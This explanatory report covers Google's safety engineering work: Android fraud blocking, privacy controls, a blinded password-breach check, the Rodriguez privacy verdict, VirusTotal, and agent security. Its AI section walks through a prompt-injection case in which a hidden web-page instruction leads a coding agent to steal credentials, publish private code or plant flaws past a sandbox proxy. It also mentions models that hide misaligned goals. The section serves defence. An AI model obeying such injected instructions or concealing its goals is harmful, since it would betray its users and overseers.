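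Some harmless apps need these permissions, including the device-management apps that companies use to control employees' phones and often install from outside Google Play. In *Play Protect is blocking our DPC app* (2025), a post on the Android Enterprise Community forum, a developer reported that Play Protect had begun blocking such an app on new phones. In a separate thread with the same title, the developer of another device-management product described more than four unsuccessful appeals over two months. Google advises developers to request as few permissions as they can and lets them appeal. Two complaints are too few to establish how often the problem occurs.

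Many wrong blocks may still be worth accepting if each fraud is costly enough. In 2023, OCBC, a Singapore bank, annoyed many customers when its app began reacting to apps it judged "high-risk", often wrongly. According to Techgoondu, the bank said the feature had saved more than 30 customers over S$2 million in one month. That is roughly S$60,000 each, compared with an inconvenience for other customers. The trade-off is worse for small developers, who may lose customers when their apps are wrongly blocked and gain nothing from the frauds that blocking prevents.

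### The dispute over who controls Android

Blocking sideloaded apps also strengthens Google's control over Android. Enhanced fraud protection does not apply to apps from Google Play, so developers whose apps need to read text messages have a good reason to distribute them there. Developers who think a block is wrong have to appeal to Google.

The same objection is behind a larger dispute over Android developer verification. Google announced in August 2025 that developers would have to prove their identity and register their apps, even if they never used Google Play. Otherwise, people could not install those apps in the normal way on certified Android devices, those that come with Google's services. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cited an estimate that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside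 China.

The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores. In November Google announced that it would begin extending the rule to the rest of the world in January 2027. The expansion will start with the same seven stores and reach every source of apps over several months, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

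More than 30 organisations have signed an open letter against the plan, according to Nextcloud, one of the signatories. Others include the Chaos Computer Club and the Free Software Foundation. heise online's *Android* reported their accusation that Google was making itself the gatekeeper for distribution channels it does not run. The campaign's website, Keep Android Open, calls the security argument a "smokescreen". It argues that Play Protect can already scan for malware without knowing who wrote it, that criminals can still register, and that registering is often unsafe for dissidents.

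F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps, has called the rule an "existential" threat. F-Droid builds each app from its public source code and signs the result itself, so developers cannot hide anything in it. OSnews argued that registration by individual developers does not fit this arrangement. Google has since published a guide to registering apps on open-source catalogues.

Google replies that anonymity lets the same criminals return under new names after it removes their apps. When Google (2026) brought the fraud block to all Android users in Malaysia, it presented developer verification as another protection against repeat offenders. It also points out that experienced users can still install unregistered apps. According to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the user turns on an option in the developer settings, unlocks the phone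 again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Installing an app from a computer with Android's developer tools avoids the wait, and students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing identification.

Experienced users now have a way to install unregistered apps, so Keep Android Open goes too far when it claims that Google will block all of them. The 24-hour wait is a sensible defence against scammers who rely on rushing their victims, though it would do less against those who spend weeks gaining a victim's trust.

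The objectors' argument about Google's power is stronger. The bypass runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without releasing a new version of Android, so the company could make the bypass harder to use or remove it. Google says registered apps account for over 99% of installations, but that figure mostly reflects popular apps and gives little idea of how many small developers the rule affects. Identity checks can also fail, as Google's advertiser check did with the false Vodafone subsidiary. Google does not appear to have published evidence yet that fraud has fallen in the first four countries.

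Google has also loosened its control by beginning to let people get rival app stores through Google Play, according to *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Developers who use those stores will still have to register with Google once the registration rule covers every source.

### What Google credits to its centres

Google does not appear to credit any of these features to a safety engineering centre. It attributes the original block to its partnership with Singapore's cybersecurity agency, and it developed the lock on Play Protect with other Singapore authorities. Kleidermacher, who announced the wider in-call restrictions, runs Android security and privacy engineering.

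The Hyderabad centre comes closest to being credited with these protections. When it opened in June 2025, News On AIR reported that it would use AI to provide scam alerts through Gemini Nano and strengthen Play Protect. But Google had already launched Scam Detection, and the fraud block had reached India eight months earlier. In the charter, Adkins and Lobana present the block alongside the centre without crediting the centre for it, and Kotsovinos's post on the Indian screen-sharing pilot doesn't mention the centre.

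Google's *Our fight against fraud*, a post about an anti-scam summit that a Google Safety Engineering Center hosted in Zurich, mentions Scam Detection but does not credit the centre with building it.

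## Privacy controls and password protection

On its page for the Munich centre, Google credits the centre with the privacy settings in the Google Account and a password manager that warns people when one of their passwords has leaked. Both come from privacy engineering, which means building promises about personal data into the software that handles the data.

If a company promises that users can have their searches deleted after three months, its engineers need a setting where users can request this and a default for the many people who will never open it. They have to trace every system that receives a copy of a search, because leaving copies in the advertising logs would break the promise. They also need a rule that defines when the three months begin and whether backups must be deleted too.

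### The Google Account settings

According to Google's profile of the Munich site, a team there under Stephan Micklitz, a director of engineering, developed My Account, which later became the Google Account. One of its tools, My Activity, lets users see the data Google has collected from their use of its services. Activity controls let users choose which data Google uses to personalise those services, and Privacy Checkup takes them through the most important settings. Munich engineers also put privacy controls inside individual products so that people would not have to look for the account pages. Search had them by May 2019, when Google was adding them to Maps, YouTube and its voice assistant.

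Defaults probably matter more than any of these tools, since most people don't read settings pages. Jochen Eisinger, a director of engineering at the Munich centre, argues that people want to browse without worrying about privacy, so engineers must give them "safe and reasonable default settings".

Google's sign-up screens have arguably not made privacy choices clear enough. In the Arizona Attorney General's *Expert Supplemental* (2022), an expert described a sign-up process that created accounts with ad personalisation and Web & App Activity already on. The latter saves what people do on Google's services. People had to tap a small "More options" button to see either choice. Anyone who went straight to "I agree" had technically accepted both settings without learning that they existed. Google may have changed these screens since.

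### Checking a password without revealing it

In an attack called credential stuffing, criminals take usernames and passwords stolen from one website and try the same pairs on many others. It works because people reuse passwords. A browser could warn users if it knew which pairs had leaked. But if it checked by sending each password to Google, Google would hold everyone's passwords. Google could instead send its list of leaked pairs to every browser, but that would give billions of stolen passwords to anyone who wanted them.

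*Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that avoids both problems by combining hashing, a shared prefix and blinding.

Hashing turns a username and password into a long number. The same pair always gives the same number, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. An attacker can still guess passwords and hash each guess, so the researchers chose Argon2, a hash function that is deliberately slow and needs a lot of memory.

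Google sorts the leaked pairs into 65,536 groups by prefix, the first part of the hash, so the browser can ask for one group instead of the whole list. Blinding a hash means multiplying it by a secret number, so that someone who sees the result can't recover the hash. Google blinds every hash on its list before anybody requests a group.

In this invented example, each hash has four digits and the prefix is the first two. Asha logs in to a website with a password that has leaked. Google's secret number is 3. Its list has three leaked pairs with the prefix 42, whose hashes are 4203, 4217 and 4288. Google multiplies each hash by 3 and stores the results, which are 12609, 12651 and 12864.

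| Who acts | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asha's browser | Hashes her username and password | 4217 |
| Asha's browser | Multiplies the hash by its own secret number, 5 | 21085 |
| Asha's browser | Sends Google the prefix and the blinded hash | 42 and 21085 |
| Google | Multiplies the blinded hash by 3 | 63255 |
| Google | Returns that number with its stored group for prefix 42 | 63255, and the list 12609, 12651, 12864 |
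| Asha's browser | Divides 63255 by 5 to remove its own secret | 12651 |
| Asha's browser | Finds 12651 in the list and warns her | Match |

The method works because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Asha's browser ends up with her hash multiplied by Google's secret number, which is the form in which Google stores it. Google sees the prefix and a blinded number but not 4217. The browser makes the final comparison itself, so Google doesn't learn whether there was a match. The browser picks a new secret number for every request.

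If the scheme used ordinary multiplication, Asha's browser could divide 63255 by 21085, discover that Google's secret is 3 and recover every hash in the group. The real system therefore multiplies points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is quick but finding the multiplier afterwards is practically impossible. If *H* is the point for Asha's hash, *a* is her browser's secret and *b* is Google's, the browser sends *aH*, Google returns *abH*, and the browser removes *a* and looks for *bH* in the list.

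The check looks up the exact pair of username and password, which makes false alarms rarer. Some other services at the time looked up only the username, so they could warn people who had already changed their password. Others looked up only the password, so they could warn someone because a stranger had once used the same one.

### What the privacy costs

The prefix does reveal a little. Thomas and colleagues estimated that each user would share a prefix with at least 357,000 other username and password pairs around the world, which makes it hard to single out a user from the prefix alone. But an attacker who controlled the server and already knew Asha's username could hash her likely passwords and discard every guess with the wrong prefix. Li, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Protocols for checking compromised credentials*, analysed weaknesses of this kind in several breach-checking services,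 including Google's.

A variant of the method takes the prefix from the username alone, so the prefix reveals nothing about the password. However, hashing takes the browser twice as long, and fewer usernames share each prefix (about 60,000). Thomas and colleagues launched with the original version and said they planned to move to the variant.

Bigger groups would hide people better, but the browser has to download the whole group for each check. Making the prefix one bit shorter doubles the size of each group, and the researchers calculated that it would nearly double both their running costs and the network delay. They estimated that the service would cost about $85,500 a year for 500,000 users. Half of all checks took more than 8.5 seconds, and one in ten took more than 18, though people could keep browsing while they waited. In this kind of work, how much privacy a company promises often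 depends on how much delay and expense it will accept.

### The 2019 field study

Thomas and colleagues tested the method with a Chrome extension, which 667,716 people installed between 5 February and 4 March 2019. The extension checked about 21.2 million logins against more than 4 billion leaked pairs and sent back anonymous reports. It found leaked pairs in 316,531 logins, or 1.5%.

People were much more careful with government and financial accounts than with entertainment accounts. Leaked pairs were used in 0.2% of logins on government sites and 0.3% on financial sites, but 6.3% on entertainment sites such as video streaming services. Some of the entertainment accounts were probably shared household accounts that nobody felt responsible for.

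Users changed their password after 26% of the warnings, and 94% of the new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones. They told the extension to ignore another 26%. By the end of the study, users had done neither for about half of all warnings.

The 1.5% figure is probably too low for the general public, because people who install a security extension are likely to be more careful than average, and because the extension counted a safe login every time but a leaked pair only once. The study had no comparison group for the 26% figure, so some users might have changed their passwords without a warning, although it's hard to believe that many would have done so in the same four weeks.

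The study is still better evidence than most of what Google publishes about its protections. For Google Pay's scam warnings, the company reported only how many it showed. In this study, it also reported what people did next, how often they did nothing, and where its sample was biased. It did not measure how many account takeovers the new passwords prevented.

These results are more than seven years old and describe an optional extension. Google was already building the check into Chrome by March 2020, according to *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* (Wright and Mooney, 2020). Many people with the built-in version never chose to install a security tool, so they may respond differently to its warnings.

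It is also unclear how much of this work was done in Munich. Google lists the password manager among the centre's products, but the study gives only Google and Stanford University as affiliations and doesn't mention an office. The researchers finished collecting data two months before the centre opened.

### Rodriguez v. Google

The password checker was designed so that Google would learn as little as possible. The activity controls, another Munich product area, were the subject of a court case over data that Google kept collecting after users thought they had told it to stop.

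Web & App Activity has a sub-setting that covers Chrome history and activity on other companies' sites and apps that use Google services. Users can turn off just the sub-setting or all of Web & App Activity. In Rodriguez v. Google, which began in 2020, users who had turned off either one complained that Google still collected data about their activity in other companies' apps.

On 3 September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found for the users on two of their three claims and awarded them $425,651,947. The successful claims were invasion of privacy under California's constitution and intrusion upon seclusion, a common-law claim that requires an intentional and highly offensive intrusion on a person's reasonable expectation of privacy. The jury rejected the third claim, under California's computer-access law, and awarded no punitive damages.

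The case covers about 98 million people and 174 million devices from July 2016 to September 2024, according to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026). The users' lawyers had asked for $31 billion. The award comes to about $4 a person, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025).

### What the switch did

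Judge Richard Seeborg described the data flow in *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Many app developers use Google Analytics for Firebase, a free tool that shows them how people use their apps. An app with this tool automatically sends Google device identifiers and data about the user's interactions with adverts, whether their switch is on or off.

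According to Google, its systems then check the setting. If it is on, they can store the data with an identifier for the user's Google Account. If it is off, they store the data in a separate log under a random identifier for the device. Google calls this data pseudonymous. The log does not contain the account identifier, but Google can recognise the same device later and so work out that someone who saw an advert went on to buy something. Google encrypts any identifiers that appear in both logs and discards the key after six days. It also forbids employees to join the two sets of data.

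The switch changed the link between the data and the account, but the data still went to Google.

The users' technical expert disputed how much protection this gave, arguing that Google checked the setting only after it had collected and saved identifying details. Seeborg found no evidence that Google had used the data to build targeted marketing profiles of these users, and wrote that the company made considerable efforts to keep the identifiers separate.

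### Google's defence and the evidence against it

Google's main defence was that it had told users all this. The settings page offered users a choice of what Google would save "in your Google Account", and Google argued that this phrase excluded data it kept elsewhere. Its lawyer, Benedict Hur, also pointed to an "Are You Sure?" screen that appeared when people turned the switch off and linked to information about what Google continued to collect. He stressed that nobody had leaked, sold or misused the data.

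To understand the switch as this defence requires, users had to notice the words "in your Google Account", realise that Google also keeps data outside accounts, and conclude that the switch did not apply to that data, which is a lot to expect. Google's *Privacy Policy* explains that the company stores data under device identifiers when people are signed out, but few people would think of that while signed in and looking at a switch marked "off". The jury's foreperson, Michael Bowman, told the lawyers afterwards that the average user is "probably a skimmer" and that the consent wording should be more obvious.

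Google's own documents were more damaging. In a survey the company had commissioned, participants expected the switch to stop Google saving their activity. One employee called the wording "very deceptive" in an email, and another document described it as "intentionally vague". According to Techzine's *Privacy features Google also hard to understand for own CEO*, testimony in the case indicated that even Pichai could not explain the control.

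Internal complaints can look worse in court than they did when employees made them. Google said that several of these employees were unfamiliar with the setting, and Seeborg accepted before the trial that staff at large technology companies routinely suggest improvements. The survey is harder to dismiss because it directly tested the question at issue in the case.

### The position in late 2026

After the verdict, the users asked for another $2.36 billion, which they said was Google's profit from the data, and for an order requiring Google to stop collecting the data and destroy it, along with any models built on it. Google replied that a ban would "cripple" an analytics service used by millions of app developers. It also asked the judge to break up the class of users, which would have cancelled the verdict.

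Seeborg refused all of this in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Equitable Relief* (2026). He held that the violation lay in what Google had told people about the data collection, which was not unlawful in itself. By then, Google had changed the text at the top of the Activity Controls page to warn that Google can collect and use data "not associated with your account" whatever the settings. Seeborg thought this fixed the main problem. The users objected that Google had added nothing beside the switch, which seems fair given what the foreperson said about skimming.

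Google again asked the court to set the verdict aside, reportedly arguing that collecting pseudonymous data could not be highly offensive. Seeborg refused in late August 2026, writing that "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost," according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). He also awarded the users' lawyers $146.8 million, as Law360 reported in *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. The fees come out of the users' compensation, leaving a little under $3 a person before interest.

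MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported that Google filed notice of an appeal on 21 September to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. While the appeal is pending, users will receive nothing, and Google can still keep the data it has and collect more.

### Whether Munich built the switch

Google lists activity controls among the Munich centre's initiatives, and Web & App Activity is one of those controls. However, Google does not appear to have said publicly which team built it, wrote its description or decided what the analytics tool would collect. After the trial, a product manager for Web & App Activity gave the court a statement about the new wording, but the judge's order does not include the manager's place of work. This evidence is not enough to blame the Munich centre for the verdict.

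But the centre's publicity encouraged the same misunderstanding. On one version of its Munich page, Google quotes Royal Hansen, a vice-president for privacy, safety and security engineering, as saying that users can choose "the level of data collection they feel comfortable with". In an interview about the centre, Google also told readers they could set up their accounts according to whether they wanted data collection to continue. In court, the company argued that the switch controlled only what it saved in the account.

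If the requirement was to keep account identifiers out of the separate log, this control may well have passed thorough testing every time. A requirement that, say, nine in ten users can correctly describe what happens after they turn the switch off would have exposed the problem before launch. Google's survey came close to testing this, but the company kept the wording.

Even with better wording, Google would still have had to decide whether to collect the data at all. That decision affects app developers and the advertising business as well as privacy, so a team that designs account settings is unlikely to make it alone. A centre can be responsible for a privacy setting without having authority over what data the company collects.

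The wording was much easier to fix. Seeborg described the change Google made after the trial as "relatively costless". A Gmail employee had proposed something very similar in 2019, writing that the page should tell users that turning the setting off was like being logged out, and that Google would still record the data but not tie it to their account.

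## Malware research and the security of AI agents

Unlike Google's password checker, VirusTotal, the service at the core of the Málaga centre, is useful because it passes on what people submit.

Anyone can upload a suspicious file or web address to VirusTotal for free. The service hashes the file and, if somebody has submitted the same one before, can show the earlier report. Otherwise it runs the file past dozens of companies' antivirus scanners and lists each scanner's verdict. It may also open the file on an isolated computer and record what happens, such as which servers the file contacts. VirusTotal keeps the file. The scanner companies can get copies, and paying customers can search the collection and download from it. Walker said in 2022 that people were submitting millions of new samples a day.

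Suppose a hospital receives an invoice by email, and 5 of the 70 scanners on VirusTotal flag the attachment. The other 65 may have missed a new piece of malware, or the five may be wrong. A security analyst can look up which server the file contacts, find other files in VirusTotal's collection that contact it, and block that server for the whole hospital. The companies whose scanners missed the file can study a copy and start protecting their own customers, including many who have never heard of VirusTotal.

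Attackers can also use the service to upload new malware, see which scanners catch it, and change it until few do. But each upload can give security companies a copy, so careful attackers test their malware on private sets of scanners that don't share uploads.

For an attacker, searching VirusTotal for a file's hash is safer than uploading the file. If a spy builds a file for a single victim and later finds its hash there, the victim has probably discovered the attack, and the spy can switch to other tools. A defender who finds such a file should therefore search for the hash first and think carefully before uploading the file. Confidential documents need the same caution, since an uploaded contract may end up in a collection that strangers can search, even if it turns out to be harmless.

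Google quotes VirusTotal's head of design, Ángela Dini, as saying that "everyone contributes and benefits". Sharing probably helps defenders more than attackers, because one upload can expose malware that a criminal hoped to use many times.

Google's claims about AI and malware are harder to assess. At the Málaga opening, Walker cited a VirusTotal report that found AI was "up to 300% more accurate" than traditional techniques at detecting scripts that target common vulnerabilities, but did not give the underlying rates. If accuracy means the share of correct answers, the traditional tools in that comparison were right at most a quarter of the time, because four times any higher share would exceed 100%. The researchers may have used another measure, or tested files that older tools handle especially badly.

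### The Secure AI Framework

Google's page for the Hyderabad centre lists SAIF, the Secure AI Framework, under its work on AI. Google introduced SAIF in 2023 as a public version of the framework it uses to secure its own AI. Much of it extends ordinary computer security to AI. Under SAIF, for example, companies should include AI systems when they monitor for attacks, and automate their defences to keep up with new threats. Google Cloud (2025) describes a more detailed risk map, which divides an AI system into four components and matches 15 risks to controls.

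Agents need further safeguards because they can act on a mistake. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes two main risks. An agent may take a "rogue action", which is harmful or not what the user intended, or it may reveal private data. A common cause of both is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model treats them as the user's. Current models are vulnerable because they receive the user's request and the untrusted text with no strict separation between them.

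Díaz and colleagues propose three requirements:

- **Human controllers.** Every agent should answer to identified people, and it should ask them before doing anything critical or irreversible.
- **Limited powers.** An agent's permissions should fit the current task, so an agent helping with a short story should not be able to delete files. It should never be able to extend its own permissions.
- **Observable actions.** Logs should record what the agent received, which tools it used, what it produced and, ideally, its reasoning.

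To enforce these, they recommend two layers of defence. In the first, a program outside the model checks each action against fixed rules. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Such rules are predictable and easy to test, but they don't account for context, such as whether an email sent after reading a document is what the user wanted or an attempt to steal data.

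The second layer uses AI to make that judgement. Developers train the main model to ignore injected instructions, and smaller models look for signs of an attack. Attackers can still fool these models, so Díaz and colleagues don't consider either layer enough on its own.

Google's guidance is inconsistent about when an agent should ask permission. *Focus on Agents*, the web version of its framework for agents, calls for user approval of any action that changes the user's data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf. That covers nearly everything an agent does, and people who must approve fifty actions a day will soon stop reading the requests. Asking only about critical actions is more practical, although somebody then has to decide which actions are critical.

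Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework "aspirational" in their abstract. Google does not appear to have published an assessment of which of its agents meet it.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

A security framework has little effect on the industry unless other companies use it. Venables argued in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that such adoption requires close collaboration and a forum for it. The coalition launched in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Its founders included Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024). CoSAI (2026) announced that Meta had joined in February 2026.

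The coalition writes shared guidance through four working groups, including one on software supply chains and one on secure agent design. Sponsors fund it, but any developer can contribute to the technical work for free, according to CoSAI's code page. In September 2025 Google donated the data behind SAIF to the coalition. J.R. Rao, a co-chair from IBM, told OASIS Open that the donation would speed up the coalition's work, especially on managing AI risks.

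The guidance is voluntary, and the coalition does not appear to inspect its members' products, so membership is weak evidence that a company's agents are secure. Google does not appear to have said what its Hyderabad staff contributed to the coalition or to SAIF.

### CAPSEM and a malicious instruction

CAPSEM is a free program that puts the requirement for limited powers into practice. Google announced it to Indian developers in July 2026 and credited it to the company's Privacy and Security Research team. An early version was public by November 2025, when Google's *CAPSEM* described it as a framework for writing privacy and security policies for agents. By spring 2026 it had become a way to isolate AI agents that write code.

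Capsem runs each agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system running on a real one. Containers, a lighter way to isolate software, share the core of the real computer's operating system, and the project considers them too weak to be the outer barrier.

The virtual machine has no real network connection. Its web requests go to a proxy, a program on the real computer that decrypts each request and checks it against a set of rules. According to Capsem's *Network Isolation*, the proxy refuses requests to any site the rules don't allow and logs what happened.

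Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to collect passwords and send them to the attacker's site.

CAPSEM does not prevent the model from obeying, but an agent that obeys can search only the virtual machine and the project folder that the developer shared with it. If it tries to send what it finds to the attacker's site, the proxy blocks the request because no rule allows that site. Using the site's IP address also fails, because the virtual machine has no direct route to the internet.

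A cleverer attacker would exploit the access the agent needs for its work. The hidden instruction could be to publish the project's private code on a code-sharing site that the developer has allowed. The proxy can block uploads to that site while permitting downloads, but somebody has to write that rule, and some agents need to upload code. Another instruction could be to add a hidden flaw to the program the agent is repairing. That program is in the shared folder, and the developer may later run it outside the virtual machine.

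The list of threats in Capsem's *Security Model* is consistent with these limits. It promises protection against "unaudited" theft of data over encrypted web connections, so a theft through a permitted site should at least appear in the log. But in the June 2026 version, the log kept only the first 4 kilobytes of each upload, so it might not show everything that was taken. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security*, which covers a similar product, advises developers to assume that untrusted code will use every file, credential and connection it can reach.

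Google also says that CAPSEM keeps raw credentials "entirely outside" the agent's reach, but the project's June setup guide, *Getting Started*, described weaker protection. According to the guide, the program forwards the developer's API keys, which work like passwords for paid AI services, into the virtual machine at startup. It does not save them to the machine's disk, but a hijacked agent might still be able to read them from memory.

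The proxy could solve this by adding the real key to each request after it leaves the virtual machine. Google may have made this change before its July announcement, which doesn't explain how the protection works. Even with this change, a hijacked agent could use the key without seeing it, by sending requests to which the proxy would add the key.

Google's claim that "the wider system remains fully protected" is too strong. According to CAPSEM's documentation, it doesn't defend against some attacks on the computer's hardware. Running an agent in CAPSEM is still much safer than giving it unrestricted access to a developer's computer. The project's description, as Ecosyste.ms recorded it in spring 2026, also said that CAPSEM was not an official Google project and came with no warranty. Many open-source projects carry similar notices, so this one isn't much evidence of CAPSEM's quality, but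 it does mean that Google had not promised to support startups that rely on it.

### Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google also uses agents to find and repair vulnerabilities. Big Sleep, an agent that finds them, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software from Google and other companies. Google Project Zero (2024) reported the first vulnerability Big Sleep found in widely used software, a memory error in the SQLite database program. The team told SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and they fixed the error the same day.

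In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had helped find another SQLite flaw, which attackers knew of and were about to use. SecurityWeek reported that SQLite's developers had fixed it in late June. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attack of this kind. But Google's human analysts had supplied information about the threat, and the company did not release enough detail for outsiders to judge how much the agent contributed.

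By August 2025, Google had reported 20 vulnerabilities found by its AI agent Big Sleep, mostly in open-source software, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. Adkins, who announced the number, also appears on the Hyderabad centre's page, but that does not show that the centre helped build the agent. Google's *A summer of security* refers to a public issue tracker where outsiders can check individual vulnerabilities.

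Google DeepMind's CodeMender writes patches for security flaws. It uses a Gemini model with debugging tools to find the cause of a flaw, then tests its patch to check that the program still works. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that open-source projects had incorporated 72 of its security fixes in about six months. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn did not say how many patches the team had submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

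CodeMender can also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. The team used it to add automatic memory checks to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. A few years earlier, attackers had exploited a memory error in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made that error impossible to exploit.

Google opened a preview of CodeMender to cloud customers on 21 July 2026. Eight days later, it connected the agent to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for finding bugs in open-source software. OSS-Fuzz feeds programs large amounts of unusual input until something crashes. CodeMender now proposes fixes for the memory errors that OSS-Fuzz finds in C and C++ programs.

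The volunteers who maintain these programs may not welcome more patches. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge that AI submissions are overwhelming maintainers, and that some patches take more time to review than they save. Google's engineers are therefore checking proposed patches during the trial, and projects can opt out.

The cloud version of Google's CodeMender agent proves that a flaw is real by building a working attack and trying it in an isolated environment. An agent that can do this could also help criminals. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) say in *Now in preview* that Google will restrict the version with its specialised cybersecurity model to a small group of governments and trusted partners.

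Google's latest published totals seem to be the 20 finds it announced in August 2025 and the 72 fixes it announced in October 2025. CodeMender has gained many more potential users since then, so its current total is probably much higher.

### What security against attackers leaves out

Most of this work assumes that an outsider is trying to misuse the system. Staff at the centres are well suited to that problem, since Málaga and Hyderabad both drew on existing security teams. Businesses also understand the threat and will pay for protection. Google's policy page on security, *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, also treats the protection of AI models mainly as defence against attacks. It lists a Google DeepMind paper on the safety of much more capable AI as further reading.

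SAIF covers some failures that involve no attacker. These include accidental rogue actions, which Google says are "sometimes known as misalignment". Google's example is an agent that emails the wrong person named Mike. AI safety researchers also use "misalignment" for a more serious problem, in which a model consistently pursues a goal its developers did not intend and may hide this from them.

Google assigns the job of preventing rogue actions to "model consumers", the businesses that use a model in their products. These businesses can limit an agent's permissions, but they usually can't retrain the model or examine its internals. CAPSEM would help them with some kinds of misalignment because it treats every agent as untrusted, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has gone wrong by itself. In either case, a hidden flaw in the agent's code could still get past CAPSEM.

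The biggest gap is misuse by the agent's own user. SAIF is meant to keep an agent under its user's control and protect it from everyone else, which makes sense if the user is a developer fixing a bug. But CAPSEM protects the user's computer just as well when the user wants help building a weapon. The model's developer has to decide whether the model should refuse such requests and whether it is safe to release at all. Google's main document on these decisions is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

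## Letting regulators and outside experts inspect systems

Most of the published evidence about Google's protections comes from Google. Outsiders could check more of it if they could examine the systems, and Google set up its Dublin centre partly to let them do that.

### What Google offers in Dublin

In the 2021 announcement, Storey wrote that the centre would help visitors understand how Google's abuse-detection systems work and how the company enforces its content rules, handles incidents and works with trusted flaggers, expert groups whose reports of illegal content get priority. Regulators would get more information, in a secure place that keeps user data confidential. Once the centre was "fully operational", regulators could conduct inquiries and "official fact finding" there, including under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law on online platforms that was then a proposal.

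Storey offered researchers less. She said Google would discuss emerging risks with them and fund online safety research through the Irish Research Council, but she did not promise them any data.

A secure site makes sense for this work because the files behind a moderation decision can include private messages or images of child abuse, which companies should not email to a regulator. Officials who watch moderators at work may also learn things that a written policy leaves out, such as how a reviewer decides whether a violent video is news or propaganda.

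Very little has been made public about what anyone has seen there. In its review of the first two years, Google did not name a regulator that had taken part in any of the nearly 100 engagements, or describe any change that resulted. It repeated the aim of a "hands-on understanding" and did not mention inquiries or fact-finding. The review dates from early 2023, before the DSA's duties applied to Google's services, so a formal inquiry under the Act would have been premature. However, Google does not appear to have published a later account of who uses the centre.

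### Visits and legal powers

Suppose an official wants to know how well YouTube removes videos that incite violence. If she visits by invitation, a moderator could take her through a few cases and explain each decision. She would learn how moderation works, but not how often it fails. An inspector with legal powers could estimate that by demanding 1,000 randomly chosen decisions from the past month, asking independent reviewers to repeat them, and counting the mistakes.

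The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the European Commission inspect platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Commission officials can enter a company's premises without an invitation and require explanations of its algorithms. They could still use Google's secure rooms in Dublin for this. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover for refusing an inspection.

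Article 40 of the Act also lets researchers apply for access to company data. They apply to a national regulator instead of the company. For Google, the regulator is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides. This process opened only in October 2025, so it has probably led to few published results so far.

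Each of these large services must undergo an independent audit every year. For each legal obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The company must then publish the audit and a second document explaining how it will fix each fault or why it won't.

### What the auditors found at Google

The latest audit of Google that appears to be public covers June 2024 to May 2025. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the accounting firm EY checked 352 obligations across Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. It found that Google had met 331 of them, or 94%, in all material respects, and reached negative conclusions on the other 21. All five services failed the audit, because under the Commission's rules one negative conclusion is enough to fail a service.

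Google objects that this rule hides how well each service did. The objection is reasonable, since one of the 21 was for a product ratings policy that lacked a concise summary.

YouTube had more serious faults. EY tested ten notices from trusted flaggers and found that YouTube had not dealt with three of them promptly. Google said it had improved the process in March 2025, but EY did not test the new version. YouTube had also failed to publish 24 of its 33 relevant policies in all 24 official EU languages. Most of these policies were missing in two languages, and one was missing in 16. YouTube soon published that one in every language, but it promised only to assess the rest and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate".

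A service can pass an audit despite a fault that matters to users. From January to May 2025, some people could not report illegal e-books or audiobooks through the Play Store app because Google had accidentally turned the option off. EY gave Google Play a positive opinion with comments because users could still report such content in other ways. Most people would probably consider this fault worse than a missing summary.

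The audits seem to lead to fixes. Google had dealt with 18 of the 21 negative findings by the time it responded, and nine of those related to the previous year's audit. The remaining three seem to be the missing summary and the missing translations on YouTube and Maps.

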